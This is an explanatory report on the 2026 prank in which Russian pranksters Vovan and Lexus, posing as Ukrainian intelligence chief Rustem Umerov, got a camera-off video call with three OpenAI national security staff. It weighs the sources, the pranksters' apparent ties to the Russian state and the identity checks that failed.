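# Impersonation of Government Officials as a Security Risk for AI Companies: The OpenAI Prank Call of 2026

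## What happened on the call between OpenAI and the false Rustem Umerov?

In autumn 2026, three OpenAI employees held a 17-minute video call with a man they believed to be Rustem Umerov, the head of Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service. The callers were Vladimir Kuznetsov and Aleksei Stolyarov, two Russians known as Vovan and Lexus who have made prank calls to famous people since 2011. The pair published a recording on 11 November 2026. That evening, Biddle (2026) reported in *OpenAI Fooled by Russian Pranksters Into Thinking They Were Speaking to Ukrainian Official*, an article for the news site The Intercept, that OpenAI had looked into the call and concluded it was a prank.

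The participants discussed OpenAI's help for Ukraine in its war with Russia, including the possible use of AI for offensive military purposes. The fullest description of the video comes from an interview that the pranksters gave to the Chinese outlet Red Star News (红星新闻), *两名俄罗斯人冒充乌情报局长，与OpenAI高管对话，大谈提供军事AI可能* (2026). The screen has three tiles with name labels. One OpenAI employee sits outdoors in front of red leaves and a white-flowering shrub, the second in front of a beige wall, and the third in front of brick. The supposed Umerov kept his camera off throughout, so the employees had only a voice and a name to judge by, and there was no deepfake video to detect.

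Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Leadership Gets Fooled by Pranksters Pretending to be Ukrainian Officials*, worried that if two comedians could get a meeting with OpenAI's leaders, perhaps someone with worse intentions could too. The pranksters made a similar point in an interview summarised by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ in *Пранкеры рассказали, как украинский чиновник помог им организовать звонок OpenAI* (2026). They remarked that a company that builds defences against future threats had fallen to one of the oldest human technologies, pretending convincingly to be someone else.

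Security specialists call this social engineering, which means getting information, access or action by deceiving people instead of breaking into machines. The pranksters got three people to accept an invitation and talk, without needing an OpenAI password or a flaw in its software.

Social engineers usually work from a pretext, a false identity plus a story that explains the request. A name alone is rarely enough, because the target will want to know why the person is calling now. The caller posed as Umerov and said Ukraine wanted advanced AI for its defence. The story was plausible largely because much of it was true. Ukraine did want this, and OpenAI was already working with its government.

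Some impostors also use an introducer, a real person known to the target, who passes on the request and so appears to vouch for the caller. The introducer may be deceived too. According to the pranksters, theirs was a Ukrainian official in San Francisco who thought he was dealing with Umerov. The target can guard against both a false name and a deceived introducer with an independent check, which means confirming the caller's identity through a channel that neither the caller nor the introducer supplied, such as an embassy's published telephone number.

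### The three from OpenAI and the man they thought they had met

Sasha Baker runs national security policy at OpenAI, Caroline Zier leads its strategic initiatives, and Ben Crampton handles national security matters in Europe. Biddle counts them among the company's highest-ranking staff on military and national security questions. Headlines about OpenAI's "leadership" are slightly imprecise, but all three were senior in the area the impostor asked about.

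All three had long experience of government. Baker and Zier had held high-level posts in the US Department of Defense, and Crampton had worked in the European Union and the United Nations. Baker's role was also public, and on 22 September she spoke under her OpenAI title at a conference in New York. Anyone looking for a person to approach about military AI could have found her name in a few minutes.

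A call from a Ukrainian official would not have seemed strange to them, because talking to allied governments about defense and cybersecurity was their job. OpenAI holds a large Pentagon contract to deploy AI in classified environments, as Wilkins notes. It had also publicly confirmed that it was working with Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation to protect civilian facilities against cyberattack, according to *От защиты к испытаниям на взлом* (2026), a report on the recording from the Russian news site Life.ru.

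The real Umerov was head of Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service when the prank was reported in November 2026, as most accounts say. President Volodymyr Zelensky had moved him there on 3 August from the post of secretary of the National Security and Defence Council, which went to the former interior minister, Ihor Klymenko. *Зеленский назначил Умерова главой Службы внешней разведки, Клименко* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian investigative outlet Центр журналистских расследований, gives the number of the decree appointing Umerov as 695/2026. Xinhua's *Ukraine appoints new security, foreign intelligence chiefs* (2026) adds that he had been defence minister before he ran the council. Life.ru wrote on 11 November that the OpenAI staff thought they were speaking to the council's secretary, a title that was three months out of date. A week later, the site gave his correct title in *Украинский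 чиновник помог Вовану и Лексусу разыграть руководство OpenAI* (2026).

Umerov himself had no part in the call beyond the use of his name. He was a good choice for the impersonation because a former defence minister who now runs an intelligence service has an obvious reason to ask about military AI, and people who have worked at the Pentagon will know who he is.

### When it happened

Neither OpenAI's published statement nor the pranksters' interviews give the date of the call. OpenAI said on 11 November that it had begun its inquiry "weeks ago", so the call must have taken place before November.

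The call probably took place in the last week of September or in October, though this date is inferred and would need confirmation from OpenAI, such as a calendar entry. The pranksters say that they prepared for several weeks and posed as Umerov in his role as head of foreign intelligence, a post he took up on 3 August. If that is accurate, the call is unlikely to have happened before the last days of August. In Life.ru's version of the recording, Crampton also mentions that Ukrainian specialists had already used Daybreak Blue, part of OpenAI's Daybreak cybersecurity programme. On 24 September, the Russian state broadcaster's website ran a headline announcing that OpenAI would give Kyiv access to Daybreak, which still appears in the related news under Вести.ru's *Вован и Лексус рассказали, как разыграли руководство OpenAI*. This suggests the later date, unless the Ukrainians had the tool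 well before the news came out. The red leaves behind Crampton are weak evidence for the same period.

| Date (2026) | Event | Who vouches for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 August | Umerov becomes head of the Foreign Intelligence Service | Presidential decree |
| Unknown; several weeks before the call | The pranksters, as Umerov, contact a Ukrainian official in San Francisco, who offers to arrange a meeting with OpenAI | The pranksters alone |
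| Unknown; probably late September or October | The video call | The recording; OpenAI confirms that a call took place |
| "Weeks" before 11 November | OpenAI opens an inquiry into whether the caller was genuine | OpenAI |
| 11 November, 12:24 Moscow time | A Russian news site is already reporting on the recording | Life.ru |
| 11 November, 6:53 p.m. in New York | The Intercept publishes its story, with OpenAI's statement | Biddle |
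| 18 November | The pranksters describe their preparations to RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency | ПРАЙМ, Вести.ru |
| 21 November | A Chinese outlet publishes its own interview with them | 红星新闻 |

On 11 November, Russian readers had the story more than fourteen hours before The Intercept published. The first version in circulation was therefore the pranksters' own, in Russian, with highlights they had chosen, and OpenAI's side came out afterwards.

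### What OpenAI said, and what it did not

Biddle quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, Nate Evans, as saying that the company had begun "a thorough investigation into the call's authenticity" weeks earlier. Evans said that OpenAI, working internally and "with the relevant authorities", had concluded that the call was a prank by people with a history of targeting officials and other companies. He said it had taken action to prevent similar situations.

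Weeks before the recording appeared online on 11 November, somebody had become suspicious, and OpenAI had opened an inquiry and brought in outside authorities. The company deserves credit for that, though the suspicion came too late to stop the conversation.

Evans did not say, however, when the call took place, what raised the alarm, or how long after the call it was raised. He did not name the authorities or say whether anyone at OpenAI had tried to confirm the caller's identity beforehand. He did not mention the official in San Francisco, so OpenAI has neither confirmed nor denied that an introducer existed. He also did not describe the new precautions or comment on whether the three employees had told the impostor anything they should not have. Some of this reticence is reasonable, since publishing the company's checks would help the next impostor prepare for them, but this does less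 to explain why he left out the date and the cause of the alarm.

Accounts also differ slightly on where the inquiry stands. According to Вести.ru, the pranksters told RIA Novosti on 18 November that OpenAI had confirmed the prank and was still investigating, but OpenAI had announced its conclusion a week earlier. The company may still be working out how the meeting came about, or the pranksters may have been speaking carelessly.

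Ukraine has said almost nothing about the call. Its embassy in Washington did not immediately reply to Biddle's request for comment. Ten days later, 红星新闻 reprinted OpenAI's statement but still had no comment from Kyiv, Umerov or the official who supposedly made the introduction. That official is the only person outside OpenAI and the pranksters who could confirm how the meeting came about.

### How far to trust the sources

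The many articles about the call rely on only three sources: the recording, the pranksters' account of how they arranged it, and OpenAI's statement. The Russian articles of 18 November all retell a single interview with RIA Novosti, so their agreement adds no evidence. Wilkins relies on The Intercept.

The recording is good evidence that the three people took part and said the things heard on it. OpenAI has acknowledged the call, and its statement to The Intercept does not complain that the video was doctored. The recording is much weaker evidence of what they did not say, because the pranksters made it, chose what to release and had weeks to edit it. After they published a conversation with Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, in 2023, the Fed said the video appeared to have been edited, according to 红星新闻. If one of the three had asked the caller to prove who he was, or had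 said that a subject would have to wait for a secure line, the pranksters would have had every reason to cut that. OpenAI's silence about editing is only mildly reassuring, because the company answered The Intercept within hours of the video's release and may have wanted to say as little as possible.

The pranksters' account of how they arranged the call deserves more doubt. It is plausible but unconfirmed. They have told The Intercept, RIA Novosti and 红星新闻 much the same story, that they deceived a Ukrainian official in San Francisco, who offered to set up the meeting. But every version comes from the same two men, so the repetition doesn't corroborate it. They also have motives for telling it this way. The story makes the official look foolish, may damage relations between Kyiv and OpenAI, and would hide how they really got in if they used another route. On the other hand, they gave details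 that others could contradict, including a Google video invitation from Crampton. Inventing those details would have carried a small risk, and OpenAI has not contradicted them.

Most of that account has reached the public through outlets that depend on the Russian state. Вести.ru belongs to the state broadcaster VGTRK, and Life.ru carries a notice that it receives funding from Russia's digital development ministry. They are useful for dates and for what the pranksters claim. They are less useful on what the call meant: Вести.ru, for one, opens its report of the interview by announcing that the prank revealed OpenAI's intention to widen its military cooperation with Ukraine, which is the pranksters' own reading. (Whether the two men themselves work for the state, which they deny, is a separate matter.)

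The OpenAI staff spoke English, but Russian outlets translated their words, and some English articles seem to have translated the Russian back. Wilkins reports Crampton explaining that the line between offence and defence can be "quite conditional", which an English speaker would not naturally say. Belkin (2026), in *Пранкеры Вован и Лексус выяснили, какую помощь OpenAI готовит Украине*, uses the word *условной*, which dictionaries translate as "conditional" but which here means something closer to "notional" or "blurred". Crampton probably said something like that, but the English reports have lost the original wording.

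Translation through Russian can change the meaning as well as the style. In the same passage, Wilkins reports Crampton as saying that many of OpenAI's leaders would not want its technology used in offensive operations. Biddle, quoting in English, gives the phrase "a general reluctance on the part of many people". The Chinese translation in 红星新闻 matches Biddle's version: senior people have reservations about going too deep into military uses. If these are versions of one remark, the Russian translation turned reluctance into something close to refusal. Biddle's wording is therefore preferable where available. Elsewhere, a Russian version is reliable for the gist but not the phrasing.

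Rewrites further removed from the source are less accurate. An unsigned Ukrainian article of 12 November, *Российские пранкеры обманули топ-менеджеров OpenAI, обсудив военную помощь Украине*, says the participants discussed deliveries of weapons for offensive operations, but the impostor had asked about AI services.

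## Who are Vovan and Lexus, and do they work for the Russian state?

Western news reports usually call Vladimir Kuznetsov (Vovan) and Aleksei Stolyarov (Lexus) comedians. *Happy to Be a Weapon* (Litvinova, 2016), a Moscow Times interview with the pair, describes Kuznetsov as a lawyer and Stolyarov as an economist. They said they had been making prank calls for more than ten years, at first to Russian actors and singers, "just for the fun of it". Kuznetsov later worked for a tabloid magazine, where his calls got him exclusive stories, but he left after three years because show business bored him.

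Kuznetsov seems to have started alone in 2011, the year usually given as the start for both men. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe, a Russian newspaper in exile, he phoned Vladimir Churov, then head of Russia's Central Election Commission, that year, pretending to be the politician Arkady Dvorkovich, and told Churov that he would soon be resigning. The two men have worked together only since 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea. They soon turned to Ukrainian politicians, including President Petro Poroshenko and the mayor of Kyiv, Vitali Klitschko, according to *Pranked by the Kremlin* (2026) by EUvsDisinfo, a project of the European Union's diplomatic service that tracks pro-Kremlin disinformation.

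Kuznetsov dislikes the word "prankster". He told a magazine in 2016 that a prank is a joke, whereas he and Stolyarov "use the technique for other purposes".

### From phone numbers to go-betweens

The pair needed phone numbers for their early political calls, and Kuznetsov told The Moscow Times that assistants and aides often helped. The spokesman for Moldova's president, Nicolae Timofti, gave them the number of the president's ordinary mobile phone. They reached Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus by posing as the son of Viktor Yanukovych, the deposed Ukrainian president, and Lukashenko was apparently ready to offer Yanukovych asylum. In 2015 they rang the singer Elton John, posing as Vladimir Putin. The real Putin later apologised to John and called the pair harmless.

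In March 2016 the pranksters sent a forged letter to Nadezhda Savchenko, a Ukrainian officer on trial for murder in Russia, who was five days into a hunger strike in which she also refused water. The letter, supposedly from Poroshenko, urged her to stop, and she did. Her lawyers discovered only afterwards that he hadn't written it. Most of the duo's victims merely say something embarrassing, but Savchenko made a life-or-death decision based on the forgery.

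By 2022 they were getting institutions to forward their requests. *Playing Telephone* (Walker, 2022), a study of hoax calls to national leaders, describes how they reached Ben Wallace, the British defence secretary. Someone claiming to be an aide at the Ukrainian embassy emailed a government department, which forwarded the message to the Ministry of Defence. Wallace's staff so received the request from colleagues, which must have made it look more official than an email from a stranger. Wallace ended up talking to someone posing as Denys Shmyhal, then Ukraine's prime minister.

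Vovan and Lexus relied on timing when they called the Polish president, Andrzej Duda, in November 2022. A missile had fallen on the border village of Przewodów, and Duda spent that night on the phone to other leaders. According to 红星新闻, he talked for seven and a half minutes with a caller posing as Emmanuel Macron and said he did not want a war with Russia. The real Macron had good reason to ring Duda that night, so the caller did not have to explain why he was calling.

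The pair told 红星新闻 that politicians and large companies are easier to reach than film or music stars, whose managers and agents restrict access to them. They added that politicians and officials tend to accept online meetings arranged by a go-between. If their account of the OpenAI call is true, they used the same method, with a better go-between than the anonymous embassy aide of 2022.

Switching off the camera was also an old trick. Walker has a separate category for video calls in which the impostor said his video wasn't working. But the duo sometimes appear on screen. In a March 2026 video call to the Iranian exile Reza Pahlavi, they posed as advisers to the German chancellor, and Stolyarov wore a false moustache and called himself Adolf, according to EUvsDisinfo. Their technology has not steadily improved, and they seem to use whatever will work on the person they are calling.

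They also reuse identities, often after an earlier call under the same name has become public. The table combines calls listed by Walker with others reported by 红星新闻, EUvsDisinfo and The Moscow Times (2021).

| False identity | People who took the call |
| --- | --- |
| Petro Poroshenko | Recep Tayyip Erdoğan (2016), Zoran Zaev of North Macedonia (2019), David Cameron (2024) |
| Volodymyr Zelensky | Emmanuel Macron (2019), Jerome Powell, Christine Lagarde and Henry Kissinger (all 2023) |
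| Nikol Pashinyan, Armenia's prime minister | Boris Johnson (2018), Jean-Claude Juncker and Federica Mogherini (2019) |
| Greta Thunberg | Kamala Harris and Justin Trudeau (both 2020) |
| Denys Shmyhal | Ben Wallace and Priti Patel (both March 2022) |
| Leonid Volkov, aide to Alexei Navalny | Amnesty International (February 2021); a second attempt, on a European security body, failed |
| Rustem Umerov | Deividas Matulionis and Madis Roll (May 2026), OpenAI (autumn 2026) |

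The Volkov case is the only known failure in the table. In April 2021, two months after the Amnesty call, Volkov announced that the pranksters had used his name to try to set up a conference call with the European body. Other failures may well have gone unreported, since neither the pranksters nor the people who see through them have much reason to publicise them.

### Twenty hoax calls

Walker's *Playing Telephone*, published in July 2022 by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, lists 20 successful hoax calls between 2003 and March 2022, mostly to heads of government, ministers and people of similar standing. Kuznetsov and Stolyarov account for 14 of them, though one is only "possibly" theirs. In that call, someone posing as the Belarusian opposition leader Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya met the Danish parliament's foreign policy committee.

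Vovan and Lexus teamed up in 2014 and made 14 of the 15 calls counted since then. The American comedian John Melendez made the other one, reaching Donald Trump in 2018 by posing as a senator. The duo used a Ukrainian identity in six of their 14 calls.

This is the most systematic list available, but it cannot show how common impersonation is. Walker cites press reports for the calls but does not explain the search method or the criteria for including a call. For example, Walker says the study leaves out cabinet members, yet it includes Patel, who was Britain's home secretary. The list also has no failed attempts, so it cannot be used to calculate a success rate.

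The larger problem is that the list includes only calls that someone made public. Vovan and Lexus publish nearly everything they do, while a spy who spoke to a minister under a false name would want to keep the call secret. The duo's 70 per cent is therefore their share of the hoaxes that became news, and their share of all such calls could be far smaller.

### The false Umerov in Vilnius and Tallinn

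In May 2026 the pair posed as Rustem Umerov, then secretary of Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council, in phone calls to Deividas Matulionis, national security adviser to the president of Lithuania, and Madis Roll, his Estonian counterpart. Both men have confirmed the calls, according to razomua.media's *AI Voiced Umerov, and an Advisor Believed It*, which relies on the Lithuanian news site Delfi and the Estonian broadcaster ERR.

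The callers again used a real problem as their pretext. Ukrainian drones bound for targets in Russia had been straying into the Baltic states, and the Lithuanian president had publicly warned "warring parties" not to use his country's territory for drone strikes. On 19 May the public broadcaster LRT (2026) reported Matulionis as saying that the warning was aimed mainly at Russia. A call from Ukraine's security chief about stray drones would have been normal that month.

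According to *Lithuanian President's Advisor Falls Victim to Russian Pranksters* (2026) by the Belarusian outlet Nasha Niva, which summarises Delfi's report, Matulionis told the caller that Lithuania still supported Ukraine, did not blame it for the drones, and feared that Russia would use such incidents as a provocation. He also mentioned plans to strengthen air defence and bring in Ukrainian specialists. Matulionis insists that he disclosed nothing secret. In the pranksters' version, as reported by razomua.media, he also said that Lithuania deliberately avoids criticising Kyiv in public, and he discussed purchases of low-altitude radar. Much of this was close to his public position, except for the admission, if the pranksters' version is right, that Lithuania was holding back criticism.

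Matulionis knows Umerov personally and says he was therefore "almost certain that I was talking to him directly". He believes the callers used AI to reproduce Umerov's voice. razomua.media treats this as established and calls it the first publicly confirmed case in which a voice clone (synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person) fooled someone who knew the original speaker. The article doesn't support that claim, because it cites only Matulionis's impression and no analysis of the audio. Matulionis also has a reason to prefer this explanation, since falling for a perfect copy is less embarrassing than falling for a decent human mimic.

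Still, he may be right. Umerov has given many speeches and interviews that could be used to copy his voice. On 4 June, after the calls but before they were published, the pranksters told Life.ru at the St Petersburg economic forum that neural networks helped them in their work. The site did not report them mentioning voices.

It is also unclear how long Matulionis remained deceived. It was two months at most, because the call was made in May and published on 1 July, so razomua.media's figure of "nearly three months" cannot be right. According to Nasha Niva, the Lithuanian side checked with its Ukrainian counterparts after the conversation, but the report gives no date. If they checked within days, people in both governments knew before the summer that somebody was using Umerov's name.

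### What became of the Estonian recording

Russian media treated Roll's call more harshly. On 1 July the news site wek.ru announced that Tallinn had confessed to attacks on St Petersburg. RT, the Russian state's international broadcaster, reported that Roll had offered the Ukrainian armed forces help with such attacks. Its Spanish and Russian services published the story within five minutes of each other.

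These outlets attribute much milder words to Roll. In RT en Español's *Asesor presidencial estonio cae en una broma y ofrece ayuda a Kiev* (2026), he asks the caller to let him know if problems arise with coordination "of the attacks". But RT put "of the attacks" in square brackets, which usually means an editor added the words. Two days later, the far-right magazine ZUERST! published a longer German version in *Im Fake-Telefonat* (2026). In that version, Roll says he hopes he can help if there are coordination problems and is sure that the defence ministers are in touch about the matter.

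Neither version makes clear what he was offering to coordinate. He may have meant attacks, or keeping Ukrainian drones out of Estonian airspace, where they had been a problem for weeks. These quotations alone don't justify the word "confessed", though the full exchange, including the question he was answering, might show which he meant.

### Was this public before the OpenAI call?

The Baltic recordings were almost certainly public before the OpenAI call. The call probably took place in late September or October, about three months after they were released. Even if it took place at the end of August, the earliest plausible date, the recordings would have been public for nearly two months.

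By August, outlets had covered the false Umerov in at least Russian, Spanish, German and English, and Umerov had made a statement about it, according to razomua.media. It would be harsh to expect three Americans and Europeans at an AI company to follow Baltic prank calls. The Ukrainian official in San Francisco, if he exists, has less of an excuse, because he was working for the same government as the man these callers had just impersonated.

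### Direction, support and shared interest

The claim that the duo "work for the Kremlin" can mean that the state directs them by choosing their targets or giving them orders, that it supports them with money, airtime, information or protection, or that they share its goals but act on their own. The evidence for these three possibilities varies widely in quality.

By their own account, Vovan and Lexus want much the same things as the Russian state. In 2016 they told The Moscow Times that they had a firm pro-Kremlin position and that Putin was off limits. Asked whether they minded being a weapon in the Kremlin's hands, Kuznetsov answered, "Why not, if it's in line with what we feel". After the OpenAI call they told RIA Novosti that they hoped the company's "aggressive zeal" would now cool, Вести.ru reported. They also use their Telegram channel, which has more than 181,500 subscribers, to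 raise money for supplies to Russian troops at the front, according to EUvsDisinfo.

Their choice of targets is consistent with working for the Russian state. AFP's *Hi Elton, it's Putin! Russian duo ruffle feathers with prank calls* (2016) described their victims as mostly foes of the Kremlin, and Walker found few exceptions six years later. One exception is Lukashenko, a Russian ally.

The timing of their calls and releases is weaker evidence that they work for the state. They tend to call when a subject is in the news, but so would any journalist. The gap before publication varies. The call to Macron was online within days of Zelensky's election, according to AFP's *Russian comedians say pranked France's Macron in 'Ukraine president' call* (2019), while the Baltic calls took at least a month to appear. razomua.media interprets the Baltic delay as an attempt to maximise the effect, which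 may be right, but independent entertainers would also wait for a good moment.

There is solid evidence that the Russian state has supported at least their careers. According to EUvsDisinfo, they had a show on NTV, a Kremlin-controlled channel, from 2016, and the state-run Channel One took them on after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. EUvsDisinfo also reports that in 2024 they received the Order of Friendship, a state decoration, for strengthening "mutual understanding among peoples". The television work matches Kuznetsov's 2016 announcement that they were "on staff at a major national television channel". Litvinova noted that Russia's security services took no action over a run of hoaxes in which the pair had impersonated Putin and a Russian ambassador.

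There is good reason to doubt that Russian intelligence gives Vovan and Lexus private phone numbers, though Walker notes that many people believe it does. The same study includes other pranksters who reached leaders, apparently without help from any government. Two Miami radio hosts reached both Hugo Chávez and Fidel Castro, two Canadians reached the UN secretary-general, and a Spanish radio station reached Evo Morales. Vovan and Lexus say that reaching OpenAI took one obliging official and a few weeks.

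The most important evidence that the Russian state directs Vovan and Lexus comes from Britain. After the calls to Wallace and Patel in March 2022, the prime minister's spokesperson said that "the Russian state was responsible for the hoax telephone ...". This was a formal attribution by a government that may have had intelligence it could not publish. But the calls had also just embarrassed two of its senior ministers, and "responsible" could mean anything from ordering the calls to knowingly allowing them. Walker, who quotes the statement but gives no evidence for it, still described the duo four months later as "possibly with Kremlin connections".

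EUvsDisinfo concludes that the calls are part of the Kremlin's wider "FIMI" operations, an EU term for foreign information manipulation and interference. It bases this on whom the pair target, how well their recordings suit Moscow's arguments, who broadcasts the recordings and how the state has rewarded the pair. This is good evidence that the pair share the state's aims and have its support. However, the article cites no order, no payment for a particular call and no witness to either. Its closing phrase, "state-aligned influence", is a weaker claim and better supported.

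Matulionis, too, rejects the word "prank" and calls the affair an operation by Russian special services. His view deserves some weight, since he advises a president on national security and may have seen more than he can discuss. But the reason he gives in public is that the callers were very professional. Vovan and Lexus have had over twenty years of practice, and if they did clone a voice, that would hardly prove state help in 2026.

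Ukraine's military intelligence has made a milder accusation. On 31 October, eleven days before the OpenAI recording came out, Izvestia reported that the agency had added both men to its public database, which RIA Novosti identifies as War and Sanctions, for "systematically" discrediting Ukraine since 2014. Вести.ru lists the grounds as posts in support of the Russian authorities, fundraising for the war, and visits to Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk. The list doesn't include working for Russian intelligence, which Kyiv would presumably have alleged if it could. However, Вести.ru is Russian state media and may have left something out.

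The duo have denied government ties for at least ten years, most recently in connection with OpenAI, as Biddle notes. Their denials are weak evidence, since they deceive people for a living and would deny ties whether or not they had them. Kuznetsov's best argument, made mostly as a joke in 2016, was that the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, would have needed months to approve the Savchenko letter. But the call to Duda, made on the night of the explosion, does look more like the work of two people who can decide for themselves than of an agency that has to ask permission.

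On the public evidence, Kuznetsov and Stolyarov are state-linked in the sense that the Russian state has employed, promoted and decorated them for work it approves of. Nobody has shown publicly that the state chose OpenAI as a target or helped them gain access. OpenAI's statement did not mention the Russian government.

Whether the pair work for the Russian state matters less for OpenAI's security than it does for diplomacy. Walker pointed out that both answers are bad, because if the state helps them, an adversary can fairly easily place false calls to leaders, and if it doesn't, almost anyone can. Even if the two men acted on their own, they could still have given the unedited recording to anyone in the Russian government who wanted it.

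## How did they get the meeting, and where did the identity check fail?

By their own account, Vovan and Lexus reached OpenAI through a senior Ukrainian official in San Francisco. They contacted him posing as Umerov, and he arranged a meeting with the company. Crampton sent a video invitation, and the three employees joined. At each step, somebody accepted that the man was Umerov, although there was some way to find out that he wasn't.

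Only the call itself is on the recording, and the earlier steps rest on the pranksters' word.

### The official in San Francisco

It is unknown what convinced the official that he was dealing with Umerov. The pranksters gave RIA Novosti what they called the short version, that they simply contacted the official as Umerov. ПРАЙМ's report of the interview does not mention whether they phoned or wrote, or what they said. Journalists have not published the official's name, so outsiders cannot ask him.

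Umerov was new in his job, which may have helped, since the official may have had no established contact with his office. An intelligence chief can also avoid the usual channels or ask for discretion without seeming odd.

Accounts differ on whose idea the meeting was. *Росіяни видали себе за українських посадовців і обманули OpenAI* (2026), in which the Ukrainian news site Главком summarizes The Intercept's article, says the pranksters persuaded the official to help. Wilkins, who relies on the same article, writes that the official offered to help. The pranksters told 红星新闻 that he volunteered and almost did their work for them. If he did volunteer, that would help explain why he wasn't suspicious, since the man he took for Umerov had not asked him for a meeting with OpenAI.

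The official also had his own reasons for wanting the meeting. The pranksters say he had been trying for some time to build ties with OpenAI through the Ukrainian diaspora in California. According to Вести.ru, he hoped Umerov would persuade the company to provide its most advanced models and military AI, as well as ordinary civilian technology. He therefore had more to gain from passing the request on than from questioning it.

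Yet he could have checked more easily than anyone else in the chain, because he worked for the same state as Umerov. He could have asked Kyiv, through his superiors or another government channel, whether the head of the intelligence service had been in touch. The false Umerov's calls to Lithuania and Estonia, public since July, were another reason to ask. No published account mentions him asking. If he had reached Umerov's real office, he would have learned that Umerov knew nothing about it.

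Instead, the introducer apparently helped the impostor prepare. The pranksters told 红星新闻 that before the meeting he sent the false Umerov a briefing in Ukrainian, with a title that translates roughly as "On introducing frontier AI models for Ukraine's national defence". (Frontier models are the most capable ones.) The outlet gives the title but does not reproduce the document. If the briefing exists, the pranksters joined the call knowing what Ukraine wanted from OpenAI and how a Ukrainian official would put it. People tend to treat such knowledge as a sign that a caller is genuine, but here it would have shown only that the caller had read the introducer's briefing.

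### How the request reached OpenAI

OpenAI's staff believed that Umerov wanted to talk to them because a Ukrainian official told them so. According to the pranksters, this official was already in touch with Baker. In Главком's version, he knew her through her earlier work at the Pentagon. In ПРАЙМ's version, she had kept close contacts with Ukraine since her Pentagon days, but he may not have been one of them. Neither version comes from Baker or OpenAI. The difference matters somewhat because someone she had known for several years would deserve more trust than a recent contact. But even an old friend could have sincerely believed the request was real and been wrong.

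OpenAI had at least three ways to check that did not depend on him. It could have called Ukraine's embassy in Washington or asked the Ministry of Digital Transformation, already a partner in its cybersecurity work. It could also have used its contact with the defence ministry, which Umerov used to run. According to Wilkins, Crampton says on the recording that OpenAI dealt with that ministry mainly through a colleague in Washington who had previously worked with its Delta team. That colleague could probably have found someone able to reach Umerov's office.

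Asking the official to confirm the request would not have been an independent check, because he would have said in good faith that Umerov wanted the meeting. Asking him how he knew it was Umerov might still have helped. If he could only answer that a man had contacted him under that name, he and the person asking might both have seen the problem.

Nobody has reported that OpenAI made any of these checks. Somebody may have asked the wrong person and received false reassurance, or sent an enquiry that nobody answered. Umerov's real office almost certainly didn't answer a question about the meeting beforehand, since its reply would have exposed the hoax.

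### Several weeks and an invitation

By the pranksters' account, Crampton sent his invitation after several weeks of arrangements. If the official's contact was Baker, somebody at OpenAI had presumably passed the matter on to Crampton. In that case, he was relying on a stranger's claim, relayed first by an official and then by a colleague. It would not have felt third-hand to him, because the official and the colleague were both real.

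If the exchange lasted weeks, as the pranksters say, that counts against OpenAI more than anything else in their account. Unlike President Duda on the night of the missile, OpenAI would have had plenty of time to call the embassy without delaying anything. The long exchange may even have made the request seem more credible, although it added no evidence about who was making it.

The invitation didn't verify Umerov's identity either, because it came from OpenAI. If it went to an address outside the Ukrainian government's domain, that would have been a reason to ask questions, though not proof of fraud, since officials sometimes use private accounts. 红星新闻 does not report which address the pranksters used, or whether the invitation reached them directly or through the official.

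### Seventeen minutes without a picture

The employees were expecting Umerov, and they heard a man who answered to his name. Главком, summarising The Intercept's article, confirms that the caller's camera was off. In 红星新闻's Chinese translation, Zier greets him by saying that she is glad to hear his voice again even though she cannot see him. Her remark makes it unlikely that the employees saw a face that the pranksters later edited out.

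According to Главком, Baker and Zier both said on the call that they had already met the real Umerov. So two of the three could compare the caller with their memory of him, and they were still deceived. A remembered voice is weak evidence of identity when the listener already expects to hear that person and can't see the speaker's face.

They could still have checked his identity at this stage. Asking him to switch on his camera would have forced the pranksters to use a deepfake or make an excuse, though seeing a face would not have proved who he was. A question about one of the earlier meetings, such as who else had been in the room, would have been harder to prepare for. The safest course was to end the call and ring back through the embassy. Published descriptions of the recording mention none of these checks, though the pranksters decided what to release.

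### What the introduction was worth

An introduction is reliable only if both the introducer and the person he introduces are who they say they are. Baker was apparently in a good position to judge the official's identity, but as far as anyone knows, the official had only the caller's word for who the caller was. The official's rank, honesty and acquaintance with Baker were all real, but they were not evidence of the caller's identity, and neither was his recommendation unless he had checked that identity himself.

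Such an introduction may be only weak evidence that a request is genuine, as a hypothetical example helps show. Suppose a company receives 1,000 meeting requests from people who say they are foreign officials, and 900 are genuine and 100 are false. The odds that any given request is genuine are then 9 to 1.

Suppose all the requests go through an introducer. He knows his own government fairly well, so he forwards 90% of the genuine requests, but he is easily impressed and also forwards 60% of the false ones. Alternatively, suppose the company runs an independent check on each request, and 95% of the genuine ones and 1% of the false ones pass.

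| Filter (all numbers invented) | Genuine requests left, out of 900 | False requests left, out of 100 | Odds that a request is genuine | Chance of deception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 900 | 100 | 9 to 1 | 10% |
| Introducer only | 810 | 60 | 13.5 to 1 | about 7% |
| Independent check only | 855 | 1 | 855 to 1 | about 0.1% |

The calculation multiplies the original odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the share of genuine requests that pass divided by the share of false ones that pass. This ratio is 90/60, or 1.5, for the introducer and 95/1, or 95, for the independent check. The introducer passes nearly as many genuine requests as the check does, but his ratio is much lower because he also lets in most of the impostors.

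Nobody knows how many requests of this kind are false, and the share may be far below one in ten. Even then, the independent check would raise the odds that a request is genuine far more than the introducer would. If only one request in a hundred were false, the odds would start at 99 to 1. The introducer alone would raise them to 148.5 to 1, and the independent check alone would raise them to 9,405 to 1.

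The example also overstates the value of an introduction as evidence, because it gives the impostor only one attempt. If he can approach three officials, each with an independent 60% chance of forwarding his request, the chance that at least one forwards it is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. A genuine visitor who asks only one official gets through 90% of the time, so an introduction would then be very weak evidence that the visitor is an impostor.

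It is unknown whether the pranksters tried anyone else before they found the man in San Francisco. But he may well have screened requests less strictly than the introducer in the example, since he wanted the meeting to happen. An introducer who forwards every request leaves the odds unchanged at 9 to 1.

### Three colleagues and one source

Three experienced people took the call, but as far as the public record shows, they all relied on the same introduction. Their participation therefore doesn't count as three independent judgements that the caller was genuine, because a mistake by the official would have misled all three.

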